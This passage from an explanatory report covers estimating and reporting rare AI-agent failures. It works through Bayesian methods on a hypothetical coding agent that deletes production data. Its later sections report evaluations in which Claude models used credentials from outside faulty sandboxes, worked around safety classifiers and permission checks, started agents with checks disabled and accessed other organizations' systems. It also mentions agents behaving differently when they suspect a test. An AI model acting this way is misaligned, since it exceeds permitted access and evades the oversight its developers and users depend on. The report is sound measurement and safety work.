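The weights can come from the engineers' interviews, provided the engineers leave the test result out of their answers. If they have already taken it into account, applying Bayes' theorem counts the same 30,000 tasks twice and lowers the expected number from 150 to 89 without any new evidence. A forecast from the riskiest test queries can cause the same problem, because it uses the same tasks.

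Dependence between tasks can distort the estimate more than a badly chosen prior can. If the 30,000 tasks amount to only 300 independent trials, as in the earlier template example, the weights stay nearly equal, and the developer should expect about 4,600 deletions a year.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Nobody can show that 10^-5 should get a weight of 25% rather than 10%. Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and other software reliability researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference to address this problem. With this method, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. They then report the least favorable conclusion that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains.

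For example, the developer might be 50% sure that the agent's deletion rate is at most one in a million, based on its access controls and its predecessor's record, but have no opinion about how to spread the other 50%. Let θ be the confidence before the test that the rate is at most ε, and let b be a higher rate that the agent must not exceed. After n clean tasks, the developer's confidence that the rate is at most b is at least

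θ(1−ε)^n / [θ(1−ε)^n + (1−θ)(1−b)^n].

To get this minimum, the method puts the whole weight θ on ε, the highest rate that the stated belief allows, because a safe agent is least likely to pass the test at that rate. It puts the remaining weight just above b, because an agent that breaks the limit is most likely to pass the test there.

With θ at 50%, ε at 10^-6 and b at 10^-5, the result is 57%, so the 30,000 clean tasks have raised the developer's guaranteed confidence by only seven percentage points.

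The same approach gives an upper bound on the expected number of deletions, but the worst case now assigns the remaining 50% probability to a rate of about 4 × 10^-5. An agent with a much higher rate would delete more data, but it would probably have failed the test.

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 10^-6 | Minimum confidence after the test that it is at most 10^-5 | Maximum expected deletions a year |
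|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | 420 |
| 50% | 57% | 210 |
| 90% | 92% | 46 |
| 99% | 99.2% | 22 |

The first row starts with 25% on one in a million, as did the four equal weights, which gave 150 deletions a year. The other three weights account for the difference between 150 and 420, and the developer had little reason for choosing those values.

The worst-case prior is an odd belief because it allows only two possible rates. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) calls such priors "degenerate" and explains that the results approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference as the assessor specifies more of the prior. The developer can therefore lower the ceiling by justifying one more belief, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below 10^-4.

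The method can't supply the first belief, though, and the table shows how strongly the answer depends on it. Assessors of conventional software sometimes have good evidence that a program contains no faults, and Zhao and colleagues have used conservative inference to build on such evidence. A language model that chooses its words partly at random offers little basis for that belief, but an access control that never gives the agent permission to delete production data might offer more.

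The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) develops a version that doesn't need this assumption, which would suit a test built from templates.

### The chance that the method is wrong

All these calculations assume that the method behind them is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that when an expert calculates a tiny probability, the result is the probability of the event if the argument is correct. The theory, the model or the arithmetic may contain a mistake. If the chance of a mistake is much larger than the calculated probability, the calculation alone is a poor guide to the risk.

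The total probability has two parts:

P(failure) = P(method right) × P(failure if right) + P(method wrong) × P(failure if wrong).

Suppose that importance sampling puts the agent's deletion rate at 10^-6, but there is a 5% chance that the sampler missed a common way of deleting data and the true rate is 10^-4. Then

0.95 × 10^-6 + 0.05 × 10^-4 ≈ 6 × 10^-6,

or about 120 deletions a year instead of 20. If the sampler had given 10^-8, the total would still be 5 × 10^-6, or 100 deletions a year. Beyond a certain point, a lower estimate is worth very little, and the developer gains more by checking the method.

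Ord and colleagues apply their argument to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 for a disaster involving black holes. If the argument behind that figure has a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the total probability is 10^-12, which is 10^28 times higher than 10^-40.

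That example also shows the weakness of the correction. Both one-in-a-million figures are invented, and a critic could make the risk look as large as they liked by choosing different ones. A flawed argument for safety doesn't make a disaster likely, so the second figure needs as much support as the first.

The coding agent's developer has some evidence for both the chance that the method is wrong and the failure rate if it is. The share of hidden failures that the method badly misjudged in validation is evidence of how often it goes wrong, although the developer would need 59 good estimates in a row to put the 95% upper bound on that share below 5%. The clean test makes failure rates above 10^-4 implausible, so 10^-4 is a reasonably pessimistic value for the rate if the method is wrong.

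If the developer chose the 5% before the test, the 30,000 clean tasks reduce it to about 0.3%, and the expected number of deletions to 25 a year. But if the suspected mistake is that the test left out tasks with full access to the machine, the clean result is no evidence against it, and the developer should keep the 5%.

### When to rely on counts, extrapolation or judgement

The developer now has several estimates of the same rate and should not simply average them, because the evidence that deserves the most weight depends on the situation. In the table, a near-failure is a run that got part of the way to a deletion, such as one in which the agent issued an unauthorized command that the reviewing model blocked.

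| | Direct counts should dominate | Extrapolation or importance sampling should dominate | Judgement should dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Enough representative runs to expect ten or more failures | Repeated runs of chosen queries or, for importance sampling, the model's output probabilities | Only documents and incident reports |
| Near-failures | Unnecessary, because complete failures occur | Dozens, from many unrelated tasks | None, or a few from one task |
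| Stability of inputs | Live tasks resemble the test tasks | The same kinds of task, in much larger numbers | A major change in users, tools or permissions is coming |
| Novelty of the failure | It has happened, and the grader recognizes it | A rarer or more severe form of an observed failure | Nothing comparable has happened |

When the rows conflict, the last two should usually count for more than the first two, because unlimited access and a million runs help little if next year's tasks will be different or the grader can't recognize the failure.

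For the coding agent's edits outside the requested folder, the developer can rely on counts. For deletions with the present mix of tasks, importance sampling on the riskiest tasks can refine the estimate, and the clean test sets a plausible upper limit. If the sales team makes full access the default in spring, someone has to judge how many customers will keep that setting. That judgement should supply only the share of tasks with full access, which the developer can multiply by a measured deletion rate for such tasks.

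Sometimes an estimate has to rest on expert judgement alone. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the risk from AI with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where the engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials either. It argues that risk managers often have to extract imprecise and contested probabilities from experts' qualitative assessments, and that they have no alternative when doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to use such probabilities, but it doesn't make them more precise. For a single catastrophe without precedent, the narrowest range a panel can honestly give may cover several powers of ten.

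### How a developer reports rare behavior

Anthropic's publications about its Claude models show how far current practice is from a complete estimate. In November 2026, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as "low". In tests with deliberately weakened sandboxes, the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Nobody can derive either result from the other, because the rating covers catastrophic harm and the 3.1% covers a breach that usually harms no one.

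Even the measured rate depends heavily on how the event is defined. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation that gives a model a routine task in a faulty sandbox and leaves something useful outside it. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of these scenarios. For the same models in the same test, a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), gives 21% to 32% for reaching or trying to reach outside, but only 0.6% to 1.6% for using what was there without reasonable grounds to think it was allowed.

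O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures in deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, made models reach outside the sandbox up to 96% less often.

Anthropic also cautioned, as 杨 notes, that these results are not probabilities of real-world risk. Estimating that risk also requires knowing how often real tasks combine a faulty sandbox with something useful outside it. If one task in 10,000 does, and the model behaves as it did in the test, the 3.1% rate implies about three cases per million tasks. If one task in 100 does, it implies 310 per million. The test resembles importance sampling without the final reweighting step.

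Monitoring of real use avoids that problem. For the previous version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and very rare cases in which it started other agents with those checks switched off. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A rate per completion is much more useful than "very rare", but a completion is a single output, and a long task can contain hundreds. If a task took 200 completions and the risk were the same in each, a rate of 0.01% per completion would affect about 2% of tasks, or 400,000 a year for an agent that does 20 million. The rate also includes only the cases that the monitoring caught.

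The choice of denominator can change a rate even more. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them, a rate of about one in 47,000. Anthropic found the fourth in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other incident as severe, which makes the rate about one in 120 million.

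The second rate is 2,600 times lower mainly because most of the added transcripts came from situations where such an incident was unlikely or impossible. All four incidents happened in one outside partner's cybersecurity tests, where Claude had been told it had no internet access but had been given it by mistake. For another test with the same mistake, even one in 47,000 may be far too low an estimate. The wide search is better evidence that Anthropic hasn't overlooked many similar incidents than that the failure probability is tiny.

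### Verbal ratings and numerical thresholds

Reports have used the word "low" as inconsistently as they have used denominators. Anthropic called the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". The system card for Mythos 5 originally gave the alignment risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in a later section. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary in June. More readers would have noticed the contradiction if the card had given one in 10,000 in one place and one in a million in the other.

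In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low". It believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating, but reports of incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. This is a sensible verbal version of the method-error correction, but without numbers, readers can't tell whether the company doubled its estimate of the risk or multiplied it by a hundred.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes close to a numerical estimate. It divides the risk into separate claims, such as that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that the resulting harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, explains that the report treats the risk from each type of misalignment as a product of three terms. By the post's reading, the report gives the terms levels such as "high", "somewhat low"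 and "very low", but gives one term no level.

Verbal ratings such as "low" can't be multiplied to get an overall probability. If "low" means one in ten, three low probabilities multiply to one in 1,000, but if it means one in 100, they multiply to one in a million. A wide numerical range for each term would let readers calculate a range for the whole. Anthropic could reasonably object to precise numbers for unprecedented events, since they would suggest knowledge that nobody has, but wide ranges would avoid that problem.

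Anthropic's risk thresholds don't require a failure probability either. Its biological and chemical thresholds depend on which weapons a model could help make, and whom it could help. In cybersecurity, the lower tier covers models that give meaningful technical help with known attacks, and the higher tier covers models that can carry out whole operations alone. Some of the supporting evidence is numerical. For example, Anthropic expects a model that could fully replace its research staff to score at least 85% on an internal test of diagnosing engineering problems. This score measures a model's ability rather than how often it will do harm.

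Critics want more precision even there. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of system cards, describes the assessments in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) as ultimately "a function of vibes" and asks what result would have triggered the next biological threshold. He nevertheless agrees with the decision that it had not been triggered and, tentatively, with the "low" rating for misalignment. Capability thresholds are also more practical than a limit like the aircraft industry's 10^-9 per hour, because a developer can test for a capability before release but can't test for a failure that rare.

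A numerical limit is feasible for the coding agent, but the developer has to decide before the test whether it applies to the most likely rate, the expected number of deletions or an upper bound. Suppose the developer will accept up to 100 deletions a year, or 5 × 10^-6 per task. With the equal starting weights, the most likely rate gives 20 deletions a year, which meets the limit, but the expected number is 150, which exceeds it. There is a 45% chance that the true rate is above the limit. If customers bear the losses, the developer should apply the limit to the expected number or to something stricter.

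### A report for the coding agent

A complete report on the agent's deletion risk fits in one table. The yearly count comes first because readers can misjudge a bare ratio.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The agent deletes production data without the user's authorization, and the customer cannot restore it with its own means within 24 hours |
| Exposure | 20 million tasks in the coming year, for this version, with its present tools and permissions |
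| Estimate | About 150 deletions a year, or 1 in 130,000 tasks |
| Interval | 95% probability of between 20 and 2,000 deletions a year, or between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 tasks |
| Most likely rate | 20 deletions a year, with a probability of 55% |
| Method | Bayesian updating of equal weights on 10^-3, 10^-4, 10^-5 and 10^-6, using 30,000 test tasks without a deletion |
| Effect of the prior | 22 deletions a year for an optimist and 300 for a pessimist. The lower end of the interval is the lowest rate considered, so the data do not support it |
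| Assumptions | The tasks are independent and representative, the grader catches every deletion, and the agent behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test |
| Chance of a wrong assumption | If there is a 5% chance that the test missed a risky group of tasks and the true rate is 10^-4, the estimate rises to about 240 deletions a year |
| What would change it | Any deletion, a new default for permissions, a new model version, or a group of live tasks that the test did not contain |

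Developers will find the entry on assumptions the hardest to support. For example, cheema complains that confusing wording and incomplete results leave it unclear how often Mythos 5.2 recognized Anthropic's tests. The coding agent's developer should put a number beside each assumption where it can, such as the share of planted deletions that the grader caught.

The last entry has a precedent in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, which has a section on observations that could change its assessment. For a repeatable failure, the developer can go further and calculate the changes in advance. The agent completes 300,000 live tasks in less than six days. If none of them ends in a deletion, the same four starting weights give a new estimate of about 29 deletions a year. With one deletion, the estimate would be about 80, and with two, about 170. Publishing these three figures before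 the release prevents the developer from dismissing a second deletion as bad luck afterwards.
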